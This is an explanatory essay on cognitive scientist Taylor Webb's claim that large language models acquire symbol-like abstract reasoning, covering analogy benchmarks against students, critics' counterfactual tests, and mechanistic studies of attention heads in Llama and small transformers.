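# Taylor Webb's position that abstract reasoning can emerge in large language models

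## Webb's claim and the debate it entered

Taylor Webb is a cognitive scientist who argues that large language models have acquired a real, though imperfect, capacity for abstract reasoning. A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its designers don't build in rules of logic or mechanisms for handling symbols. Webb argues that mechanisms much like these can still form during training, and that they help the models solve unfamiliar puzzles.

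Webb received his doctorate in 2018 from Princeton, where his early papers were about attention and awareness. From 2019 to 2024 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where his advisers included Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who both study analogy. He then worked at Microsoft Research in New York, followed by the Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and was back at Princeton by November 2026. His UCLA page says he studies how the brain forms structured, abstract representations from noisy perceptual input, and language models became part of this work late and unexpectedly.

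### Analogies, roles and fillers

Reasoning by analogy means solving a problem by finding the relations it shares with another problem that involves different objects. A standard example comes from an experiment by Mary Gick and Holyoak, which Webb, Holyoak and Lu later adapted for a language model in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with radiation, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. Few people solve this problem unaided, but more do after reading about a general who cannot send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he sends small groups down several roads. The doctor should aim several weak rays so that they meet at the tumour, with the rays playing the same role as the groups of soldiers.

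Analogy depends on relational abstraction, or representing how items relate to one another independently of which items they are. Someone who sees pictures of a dog, a cat and a dog, and then of a plane, a car and a plane, notices at once that both rows follow the same pattern, which psychologists write as ABA.

The letters A and B in that formula are symbols, or variables, which stand for roles that any content can fill. The rules of football similarly define what "the goalkeeper" may do without naming anyone. Variable binding is the link between a role and whatever currently fills it. In football, the team sheet links the role to a player, and when a substitute goes in goal, the club changes a line on the sheet without changing the rules. Computer scientists use the term "indirection" for looking up the person through the role.

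### The quarrel over symbols

Connectionists thought that minds might not need symbols of this kind. In their view, mental abilities arise in networks of simple units as experience adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), defending what they called the Classical view, which holds that thought has a "language" of its own, with parts that combine by rules. Their best-known argument is about pairs of related thoughts. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), which Webb wrote with Griffiths, Lake and two others, illustrates it with the sentence "dogs chase cats". Anyone who understands that sentence can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbol system can by construction represent both, because they differ only in which word fills which role, but a network might learn one sentence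 and not the other.

Connectionists answered in two ways, according to Griffiths and colleagues. Some built specialised networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed, and others pointed out that people are less systematic than the two had assumed. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) restates the challenge as explaining systematic thought without merely implementing a Classical architecture. Connectionists who reproduced a symbol system in a network's wiring would have conceded Fodor and Pylyshyn's point.

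The psychologist Gary Marcus raised a related objection. In 1999 he and his colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could learn the pattern in "ga ni ga, li na li", distinguish it from "ga ni ni, li na na", and recognise it in new syllables. The neural networks of the time tended to learn the particular syllables and fail on new ones. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus described several ways neural systems could be organised to manipulate symbols, and argued that such systems are the more likely basis for language and thought. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite him for the stronger hypothesis that the machinery for manipulating symbols must be innate.

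### Building the bias in

Webb started out closer to Marcus than his later work might suggest. In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) replaced the syllables in the infants' task with images and designed a network for this and three similar tasks. One part of the network encodes each image. Another part, the controller, has to work out the rule without ever receiving the images. The two parts are connected only through a memory with two columns, which stores each encoded image next to a label written by the controller. When a new image arrives, the network compares it with the stored images and gives the controller the labels of the best matches. For dog, cat, dog, the controller gets its first label back at the third step, which indicates that the first item has returned but carries no information about dogs.

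The network could train on as few as five of the 100 images and still apply the rule to the other 95, with at least 95% accuracy on every task. None of the rival architectures managed this in the hardest conditions, including a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. Webb and colleagues concluded that human-like abstraction requires a capacity for variable binding. The symbols were emergent in the sense that the researchers had not built them into the network, but they had built in the binding mechanism.

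Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, later gave the principle behind this and several related networks a name. An inductive bias is a feature of a learning system that makes it favour some solutions over others before it sees any data. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to reasoning. The idea extends a standard piece of information theory, in which a system compresses an input $X$ into a representation $Z$ and uses $Z$ to predict a target $Y$. The best compression minimises

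$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity tells about another and $\beta$ sets the price of losing useful information. The relational bottleneck narrows the search by allowing only representations that consist of comparisons between pairs of objects, $r(x_i, x_j)$, such as how similar the two are. The row of animals and the row of vehicles then look identical to the rest of the network, so whatever it learns from one row applies to the other. A network with this restriction has fewer solutions to search through and needs fewer examples.

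By the time that review appeared, Webb had already tried a system that seemed not to need the restriction. In early 2022 he tested GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose transformer language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), and it solved many of the abstract problems he gave it. "I was really shocked by its ability to solve these problems," he told MIT Technology Review. Heaven (2023) wrote in the magazine's article *Large language models aren't people* that Webb was used to networks with reasoning abilities specially added, whereas GPT-3 appeared to have learned them without such additions. The 2023 review stresses that language models are trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, so Webb and colleagues kept the bottleneck as a candidate explanation of how people learn abstractions from so little data.

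### Four premises

Webb's papers since then amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Language models can solve relational problems that are new to them, and can do so zero-shot, meaning without training on the task and without solved examples in the prompt.
2. Recall of similar material from the training data does not explain these successes.
3. Structured processing over variables supports them.
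4. The models learned that processing. Nobody built it in.

The GPT-3 paper supported the first premise with tests in which the model matched or beat university students in most settings. It argued for the second on the grounds that the researchers had written a central test themselves. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) defended both premises against critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*.

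The third premise began as a question. In 2022, Webb and colleagues noted that a transformer compares every item in its input with every other and uses one set of vectors to look up another, which they called "arguably a form of variable binding". They also allowed that GPT-3 might instead solve such problems all at once by sheer scale, in a way quite unlike human reasoning. In 2025, Yang and colleagues provided evidence from inside an openly available model by tracing how it handled a simple ABA task. On the fourth premise, Li and Webb (2026) report in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that varied training data matters more than the design of the network, a considerable change from Webb's position in 2020.

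The premises partly support both sides of the old debate. Abstraction seems to rely on something like variables (premise 3), as Marcus argued, but general-purpose learning can produce them (premise 4), as the connectionists argued. Fodor and Pylyshyn could have replied that a network that develops its own symbols looks like the "mere implementation" they had predicted. The strength of that reply depends on how exact the symbols are. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie between networks that implement symbol systems and networks that make symbols unnecessary. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports hidden symbolic structure across a wide range of models but still rejects the implementation view, arguing that networks implement symbol systems only approximately. "Symbol-like" is therefore a safer word for premise 3 than "symbolic".

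### Two meanings of "emergent"

The word "emergent" in Webb's titles can be misunderstood, because many AI researchers know it from a different claim. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, with scores near chance up to some threshold of scale and far above chance beyond it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

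Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the choice of metric can create such jumps. If the chance of getting any single digit right climbs steadily from 50% to 90% as models grow, the chance of getting all five digits of an answer right goes from about 3% to about 59%. A test that gives no partial credit will then show a leap even though the underlying skill rose smoothly. When Schaeffer's group rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit, they reported smooth curves. Berti and colleagues are not persuaded. They point out that such a measure treats 2724 as a near miss for 9724, and they cite other experiments in which the jumps remain when the metric changes. They also cite an analysis of several thousand models that found only gradual change, so the question remains open.

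Webb's claim does not depend on whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually, because by "emergent" he means that developers neither trained the ability directly nor built it into the model. The GPT-3 study based its case on a comparison between the model and students, not on a curve of ability against model size. Webb and colleagues noted that earlier variants of GPT-3 also did well on some of the tasks. GPT-3's scores would be the same even if every sharp jump reported in the literature turned out to be an artefact.

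David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell use "emergent" more strictly. They argue that nobody should call an ability emergent without identifying an internal mechanism that explains it at a higher level than individual weights. Berti and colleagues count the mechanism that Yang's group found as one of the few results that begin to meet this standard, which was set partly by one of Webb's critics, Mitchell. In this stricter sense, Webb's position depends on premise 3, and good test scores alone would not be enough.

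### Parrots and retrieval

Sceptics have two main descriptions of what language models do instead. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors introduced the more famous one, the "stochastic parrot", in 2021. In the lecture *ChatGP-why*, Bender (2023) defined it as a system for "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" from its training data without reference to meaning. Meaning, for Bender, is a relation between words and something outside language, and a model trained on text has only the words. Her illustration is an octopus that listens in on two people's messages and learns to imitate their small talk. When one of them writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only a stick, and asks what to do, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

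Webb's premises conflict with only one of the two claims in this description, so Webb's view of abstraction and Bender's view of meaning could both be right. If models process variables in a structured way, the stitching is not haphazard. But an ABA puzzle made of arbitrary tokens has no meaning to grasp, and a system could solve it perfectly with no more access to meaning than the octopus has.

The other description, approximate retrieval, competes more directly with Webb's claim. On this account, a model answers by recalling similar material from its training data and adapting it to the problem. There was good reason to suspect this in 2023. Heaven reports that the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4, GPT-3's successor, problems from a programming contest site. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021, when its training data ended, and none out of ten from afterwards. Webb shares the worry about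 published exams and told the magazine that "we really can't conclude much of anything" from them, which is why he wrote new tests. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, answered that even these tests were not enough to show true zero-shot reasoning.

This dispute yields a prediction, unlike the one over meaning. If models retrieve answers from their training data, their scores should fall as problems become less like anything on the web, even when the underlying relation stays the same. Webb's critics set out to test this with counterfactual tasks, which are familiar puzzles altered to look unfamiliar, for instance by shuffling the alphabet.

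## Solving new analogy problems without task training

The critics altered puzzles from the GPT-3 study, which Webb and colleagues published in a journal in July 2023. Webb's team compared text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn, with people on four kinds of problem: grids of digits, strings of letters, word analogies and short stories.

### Grids of digits

Webb and colleagues invented the grids, which they called Digit Matrices, for the study. They took the rules from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people look at a three-by-three grid of shapes and work out what belongs in the empty corner, and they replaced the shapes with digits. Here is one of their problems:

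$$\begin{matrix} 3 & 5 & 7 \\ 1 & 3 & 5 \\ 5 & 7 & ? \end{matrix}$$

The digits rise by two along each row, so the answer is 9. This rule is called a "progression". In other problems, a digit stays the same along a row or column, or the same three digits appear in every row in a different order. Harder grids have two or three digits in each cell, and each digit follows its own rule. Other problems use logic rules. For example, the middle cell of a row contains every digit that appears on either side of it.

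GPT-3 received each grid as plain text, with an open bracket where the answer belonged. It got no instructions or solved examples, whereas the 40 UCLA students it was compared with saw one easy example first. When both had to write the answer themselves, GPT-3 did better, and its odds of being right (right answers per wrong answer) were 1.88 times the students'. When both chose from eight options, its odds were 6.27 times theirs, though some students beat it and the best one solved every problem.

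Nobody had published the Digit Matrices before GPT-3 was tested on them, so it can't have memorised the answers. Its mistakes also count against the suspicion that it was only continuing familiar number sequences such as "3, 5, 7", which appear in many texts. Progressions are the most familiar of the rules, yet among problems with two rules, GPT-3 did far worse on those that included a progression. It did better when the missing digits were already in the grid and it only had to work out which of them belonged in the gap.

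Like GPT-3, students found progressions harder and did worse as the number of different rules grew. The correlation between the students' scores and GPT-3's across 32 types of problem was a modest 0.39. Webb and colleagues saw these shared difficulties as signs of a human-like process. In *Response*, Hodel and West suggested instead that people may have written down fewer solutions to complex problems because they find them hard, leaving a model with less to learn from. This explanation fits the Digit Matrices poorly, because nobody had written down any solutions to them, though it could well be true of older kinds of puzzle.

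### Letters, words and stories

Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a small, controlled setting for studying how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say i j k l should change to i j k m. Webb and colleagues wrote new problems like this and made some harder by doubling the letters, reversing their order or putting an x between them. GPT-3 did better than 57 students, with an odds ratio of 1.76, mostly because of its lead on the easiest problems. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.70, more closely than on the grids. It could also often apply a rule from letters to other ordered things, such as changing "cold cool warm" to "cold cool hot" when given that a b c changes to a b d.

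GPT-3's scores on letter-string problems fell when the researchers left out the opening line, "Let's try to complete the pattern", and when they put the problem in a full sentence, though they stayed within the range of the students' scores. The case that the problems were new to the model is also weaker for letter strings than for the grids. Hodel and West point out that Webb's group acknowledged during peer review that a number of web pages discuss letter-string problems.

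On word analogies, GPT-3 matched or beat people on three sets of problems and did slightly worse on a fourth. Word analogies are probably the least informative of the four tests, because the numerical codes that language models learn for words already capture many of the relations these problems use.

Story analogies were harder. In one set, a mule sees some pears, guesses that they are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. The solver has to choose between two stories about a girl in a record shop. In one, she guesses that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the other, she wants the records, can't afford them, and consoles herself by thinking they are probably boring. Both stories involve disappointment, as the mule's does, but only the first has the same chain of causes. The 54 students did clearly better than GPT-3, with an odds ratio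 of 0.37 for GPT-3. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the accuracies as 85% for people and 67% for GPT-3. When the characters and setting changed between the stories, as they do here, GPT-3's score was not reliably above chance. GPT-4 did better in a preliminary test.

Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the problem of the doctor and the tumour. Given the problem alone, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. After reading the story of the general, it proposed several weak rays and correctly matched the army to the rays. It returned to the injection when the researchers added two irrelevant stories, then proposed the rays again when they told it to consider the earlier stories. People show the same pattern, but this was an informal demonstration on a well-known problem, so it gives premise 2 little support.

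In *A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the grid, letter and story experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They confirmed the direction and statistical significance of the original effects on the grids and on an enlarged set of stories, but Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings. The claim that language models outperform students is therefore much better supported for the grids than for the letter strings.

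### Reordered alphabets

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues introduced the idea of a counterfactual task in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One example is arithmetic in base 9, where 5 + 5 = 11. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, but one that relies on methods specific to base 10 should do worse. The models they tested did worse on the altered tasks but still did better than chance on most of them, which suggests a mixture of general and specific methods.

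Hodel and West gave GPT-3 and 121 students letter-string problems with a shuffled alphabet, and also widened the steps from one letter to two. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of the answers right on four of the six types of problem. It kept up with the students on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which only require deleting or rearranging the given letters. The students' scores stayed high. According to Hodel and West, Webb had expected the altered problems to be much harder for people as well.

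Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested letter analogies in reordered alphabets more systematically in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. In an alphabet that begins k d r p x a f m j, for example, changing k d r p to k d r x replaces the last letter, p, with the next one, x. The same change turns p x a f into p x a m. A solver who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would write p x a g.

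Lewis and Mitchell moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet and, in some problems, replaced the letters with symbols. They used only single steps. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell as the order became stranger and fell again with symbols. GPT-4 could name the letter after a given one almost perfectly, so the models weren't simply confused about the new order.

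Letter-string problems have no single correct answer, so the type of error also matters. Someone who answers i j k e to the first example above may have followed the rule "replace the last letter with e", which fits the evidence but is less abstract. About 39% of people's errors followed an alternative rule of this kind, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

These results are a real problem for premise 2, because the models' scores dropped as the retrieval account predicts. But the scores did not drop to zero, so the models may still be doing some abstraction.

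### Moved gaps and swapped answers

Lewis and Mitchell later extended the criticism to the Digit Matrices and the stories in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). In the matrices, they either moved the gap from the bottom-right corner to a random cell or replaced the digits with symbols, leaving out progressions because the symbols have no order. With the stories, they tested whether the order of the answers mattered, and they rewrote the correct story so that its sentences no longer mirrored those of the original.

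| Version of the task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grids: original | 72% | 81% |
| Grids: gap moved | 77% | 48% |
| Grids: symbols for digits | 70% | 79% |
| Stories: correct answer first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories: correct answer second | 78% | 72% |
| Stories: correct answer reworded | 70% | 72% |

The results with symbols support Webb's position. GPT-4 had no trouble with rules such as "the same three items in every row" when symbols replaced the digits, which is what relational abstraction requires. Lewis and Mitchell also confirmed that the GPT models did better than people on the original grids.

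GPT-4's results with the moved gap count against Webb's position. The model could identify where the gap was in all nine positions, but it often failed to fill it correctly. One possible reason is that in the original layout the answer comes next in the text, and these models learn to predict what comes next. When the gap is in the middle, the model has to go back to an earlier point in the pattern. If that is the cause, GPT-4 may have found the rule but failed to apply it in an unusual place. However, nobody has shown this, and people had no such difficulty.

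The evidence from the stories is weaker. GPT-4 tended to choose whichever answer came first, while people did not. Rewording the stories lowered GPT-4's score from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%, but with only 18 stories, Lewis and Mitchell could not tell whether GPT-4's larger drop was real. Lewis and Mitchell (2025) retitled the journal version of the study *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, which better matches the models they tested.

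### Counting and code

Webb and colleagues replied only to the criticism about letter strings. They argued that problems with a shuffled alphabet require the solver both to see the analogy and to work out how far apart the letters are in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to be bad at counting, so a low score might reflect that weakness alone.

To separate the two, Webb and colleagues gave the shuffled-alphabet problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without code, GPT-4 got 21.7% right. Asking it to reason in writing before answering helped, but it still did much worse than people. With code, it did about as well as people, with no statistically significant difference (P = 0.92). The same version scored 22.5% when told not to run code, so the improvement came from the code rather than another feature of that version. Separately, GPT-4 correctly named the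 interval between two letters of the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

In one of their examples, which used Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet, q a h v changed to q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same way. The alphabet includes the runs k w b f z t and q a h v g m. Without being told to use code or that positions mattered, GPT-4 wrote a few lines of code to look up the letters' positions, and got 12, 13, 14, 15 for q a h v and 12, 13, 14, 17 for q a h m. It identified the change as moving the last letter forward two places, and applied this to k w b f to get k w b t.

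A result of P = 0.92 doesn't prove that GPT-4 and people were equally good, since a small experiment can miss a real difference. In the preprint, Webb and colleagues describe marking 120 of the code version's answers by hand, and asking again whenever it didn't give a definite answer. Hodel and West's problems were already online when OpenAI collected the training data for this version of GPT-4, so it might have seen them in training. Webb's group therefore made a second shuffled alphabet, and scores on the new version were almost the same.

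Lewis and Mitchell were not convinced. They argue that solving these problems requires understanding what "next" means in the new order, not knowing that b is the sixth letter, and that the purpose of the altered alphabets was to test that understanding. They add that Hofstadter's puzzles were never meant to depend on arithmetic.

This objection explains GPT-4's failures on Hodel and West's problems much better than its failures on Lewis and Mitchell's. Hodel and West's two-letter steps require something like counting, and GPT-4's result of 10.8% suggests that it couldn't do this. But Lewis and Mitchell's problems had only single steps, and GPT-4 could name the next letter in their alphabets almost without error. It seems to have been able to identify the letters it needed when asked directly, but often didn't use this ability to solve the puzzles.

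The code may have helped by supplying the missing ability to count, as Webb argues. But it also turned a strange problem about letters into an ordinary one about numbers, of a kind that must be common in the training data, so it may have removed the novelty that the critics wanted to test. The control can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict a low score without code. A better test would give the model a tool that finds the letter one or two places along but never returns a number, and neither side reports having tried this.

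Webb answers that people also re-represent problems. When a problem is unfamiliar, they look for a way to turn it into one they know how to solve, and he considers this the basic role of analogy in problem solving. The researchers gave GPT-4 only the unfamiliar version, and it found the conversion itself. Webb's answer seems right but incomplete. Even if the conversion removed the novelty, GPT-4 chose the conversion, and choosing a useful one is part of solving the problem. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) attributes the earlier failures partly to poor re-representation, which would make the change with code substantial. Still, looking up an item's position in a list is one of the most common operations in programming, and GPT-4 may have used it for that reason alone. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 with code can solve analogies it has never seen, but weaker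 evidence about whether GPT-4 without code solved the original letter strings by abstraction.

Webb and colleagues limit their conclusion to analogy. They allow that models may depend on approximate retrieval in other kinds of reasoning, such as logic.

This dispute rests on a distinction between a core ability and a test's auxiliary demands, meaning whatever else the test requires. Psychologists are careful about this distinction with young children, who may fail a reasoning test because they didn't follow the instructions. Webb and colleagues think language models need the same care, because a machine may have only some of the skills that go together in people. But a defender could blame every failure on an auxiliary demand. For counting, Webb and colleagues had a separate measurement of the weakness and an experiment that removed it. No one has produced similar evidence for the moved gap,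 so that result still counts against GPT-4. Auxiliary features can also raise a score. The models may have looked better than they were because the gap was at the end of the text, or because the sentences of the correct story mirrored the original.

### Newer models

Later work has tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *I-RAVEN-X*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) made text versions of Raven's matrices less familiar by lengthening the rows from three cells to ten and raising the number of possible values from 10 to 1,000. On rules that involve arithmetic, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, but DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell only from 75% to 66%. R1 did not run code, which suggests that much of GPT-4's trouble was with carrying out the steps. But reasoning models struggled when the researchers added irrelevant details and made the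 values uncertain. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini dropped from 81% to 17%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

The GPT-3 and GPT-4 scores are now out of date. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) report in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* that GPT-5 solved 54% of a set of text matrices with answer options and 61% without, compared with 43% and 44% for groups of nine people, although models did worse on matrices made of images. According to *ARCANA* (2026), language models have become the dominant approach to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two well-known sets of abstract grid puzzles. Researchers have done much less to test analogies between distant real-world subjects.

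## Symbol-like processing learned from data

Premise 3 is that structured processing over variables supports the models' successes. Test scores don't show how a model reached its answers, so both sides in the dispute over letter strings had to argue from patterns of errors. To test the premise, Yang and colleagues, with Webb as senior author, examined Llama-3.1 70B, a Meta model whose internal activity anyone can record and alter.

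The prompts used the kind of pattern that Marcus and his colleagues had played to infants. Each contained two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and a third with its last item missing. The items were random tokens from the model's vocabulary, such as "iac" and "ilege", so knowing which tokens usually occur together didn't help. Llama completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

### From words to roles and back

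The proposed explanation relies on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. For the word at a given position, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with another vector, the key, at each earlier position. It then copies a third vector, the value, mostly from the positions where query and key match best. A head can therefore use one property to find a position and copy a different property from it.

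Suppose the prompt uses ordinary words: "lamp frog lamp, cup tree cup, shoe rain". The correct next word is "shoe". According to Yang and colleagues, Llama finds it in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the last word of each complete example with the words before it. The second "lamp" matches the first, and the head copies the position of the match but not the word. The same happens with "cup", so both words now carry the same label, A. In "lamp frog frog", the match would be with the second word and the label would be B.
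2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, operate at the end of the prompt, where the next word is due. They read the labels on the last words of the two complete examples, find A both times, and predict that A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, use the label A to look up the word with that role in the unfinished example, and copy "shoe" to the output.

The third stage uses indirection, which means finding something through a reference to it, as one might use a team sheet to find the goalkeeper. The first stage passes on only relations, as the relational bottleneck does, although nobody designed it to. Webb and others had earlier built this restriction into a modified transformer called the Abstractor, which gave Yang's group the idea for the first stage.

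### Same word, different role

The main evidence comes from causal mediation analysis. Researchers copy an internal activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, and measure how the output changes. The two prompts in this experiment contained the same words in different roles:

| Prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| lamp frog lamp, cup tree cup, shoe rain | shoe |
| frog lamp lamp, tree cup cup, rain shoe | shoe |
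| First prompt, with activations copied from the second | rain |

The complete examples end in "lamp" and "cup" in both prompts. If a head's output at those positions represented only the words, copying it from the second prompt into the first would change nothing. If it represented the words' roles, the model should treat the first prompt as an ABB pattern and answer "rain". That answer is wrong for both original prompts, so the copied activation can't simply have contained it.

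Yang and colleagues scored each swap by

$$s = [\ell^*(\text{rain}) - \ell^*(\text{shoe})] - [\ell(\text{rain}) - \ell(\text{shoe})],$$

where $\ell$ measures how strongly the model favours a word before the swap and $\ell^*$ how strongly it does so afterwards. A positive score means that the swap moved the model towards "rain".

Swaps had this effect in early layers when made at the last words of the complete examples, and in middle layers when made at the end of the prompt, as expected from the first two stages. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and reversed "shoe rain" to "rain shoe", which changes the word that should come next but not its role. The effect then appeared in later layers. In each case, only a small share of the model's 5,120 heads was responsible.

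The researchers also switched heads off, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for all three types. When they switched off random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to lower the probability as much. The swaps had shown that the high-scoring heads can change the answer, and this test shows that the model also depends on them to do the task.

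### How abstract the variables are

The heads' outputs differ somewhat between words in the same role, so the variables they handle are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues measured how similar the outputs were across many prompts, and compared the results with the patterns they would expect if the outputs represented only roles or only words. For symbol abstraction heads, the correlation was 0.56 with the role pattern and 0.24 with the word pattern. Symbolic induction heads came closer to representing only roles, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.03. Retrieval heads correlated more with the word pattern (0.35) than with the role pattern (0.11), as expected if they turn roles back into words.

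So the variables are only approximately abstract. Part of each output does seem to be independent of the words, because a simple classifier trained on one set of tokens could tell ABA from ABB with over 98% accuracy in prompts made of entirely different tokens. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues said the model "more likely" implements an approximate version of the three stages. In the later version, they treat this as an open question.

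Yang's group then repeated the swaps in 12 more models, making 13 from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had the three types of head in the expected order and completed the patterns almost perfectly given ten examples. The evidence for GPT-2, an older family, was equivocal. Its four models did poorly on the task and had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA patterns and none for ABB. Wessel's follow-up on three model families, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, showed that the stages were detectable before the models became accurate. Copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%, so a model can have the mechanism and still fail because it is too weakly active.

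The three stages also appeared in two harder tasks, letter strings and word analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. The heads involved in the ABA task overlapped considerably with those for letter strings, but their overlap with those for word analogies was low and sometimes negative. The models seem to use the same general method across these tasks, but not a single all-purpose symbol processor.

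### Training networks from scratch

These experiments support premise 3, but they cannot show why the mechanism formed, because Llama's training data and design were already fixed. The GPT-3 study had suggested that the transformer design might include something like variable binding. Yang and colleagues listed two design features that might matter, the direct comparison of queries with keys and the separation of both from the values. Li and Webb later tested these possibilities by training small networks from scratch, varying the data and the design separately.

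The task had one complete example followed by two words, as in "lamp frog lamp, shoe rain". To test for symbol-like processing, Li and Webb averaged a network's activity at the third word over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts. Since both sets used the same words, the two averages, $\hat{e}_A$ and $\hat{e}_B$, differed only because of the rule. They then changed the activity $z$ at that word in a new ABA prompt to

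$$z - \hat{e}_A + \hat{e}_B,$$

and did the reverse for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer that the opposite rule requires. A high flip rate means that the network represents the rule in a way that works for any words, and that it uses this representation to answer.

| What varied | Least varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
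| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Words tied to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 words: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

The second row is the most informative. In this experiment, some words appeared only as A during training and others only as B. Every network still did well on new prompts that kept those roles, but the flip rate fell to near zero when all the words had a fixed role. A network can evidently solve the task by learning which role each word takes. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with much larger vocabularies succeeded.

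The other rows need more caution. Networks trained on 200 examples did not generalise at all, so their lack of a general rule is unsurprising. The ten rules had five items each, while the two they replaced had three, so the number of rules may not be the only cause of the increase. Some of the low figures were also temporary. Li and Webb measured each network when it first reached 95% accuracy, but networks with small vocabularies suddenly developed high flip rates too after much longer training.

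The design of the network mattered much less. Transformers that used the same vectors as queries, keys and values still had a flip rate of 100%, as did transformers with separate weights for each position in part of every layer. Replacing the direct comparison between queries and keys with a small learned network gave a flip rate of about 90%. Li and Webb also trained a plain network with no attention, and its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. It took about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

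This revises Webb's earlier suggestion. The transformer's special features may speed up learning, but a network doesn't need them to develop a symbol-like representation of this rule. The comparison with GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. Yang's group had found almost no symbol abstraction heads in GPT-2 Small, but Li and Webb's standard transformer, which had the same design, developed them when trained on suitable data.

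But Li and Webb reproduced only the first of the three stages. Their transformers had symbol abstraction heads, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. The transformers stored the last two words in separate parts of their internal state and, depending on the rule, rotated that state so that the right word reached the output. Li and Webb suspect that the other two stages need more varied rules. They don't know how the plain network solves the task.

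The networks were also trained directly on the patterns, whereas GPT-3 had no training on analogy problems. Only the mechanism in these small networks, not the ability, was emergent in Webb's sense.

A second task tested variable binding more directly. The items were arbitrary tokens, but an equivalent in words would be reading "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and answering "tall". As before, both the transformer and the plain network reached a flip rate of 100%, and tying words to roles lowered it, this time to 44%. Yang's group had only assumed, based on earlier research, that Llama could bind roles to words, so this result fills part of a gap in premise 4.

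### Parrots and innate symbols

Yang, Webb and colleagues call the three stages "strikingly at odds" with descriptions of language models as stochastic parrots or engines of approximate retrieval, because the models process symbols between input and output. They also think the stages count against the view that neural networks need innate symbolic machinery to reason abstractly. Li and Webb's results strengthen this argument, because without them the transformer's design might have counted as innate machinery.

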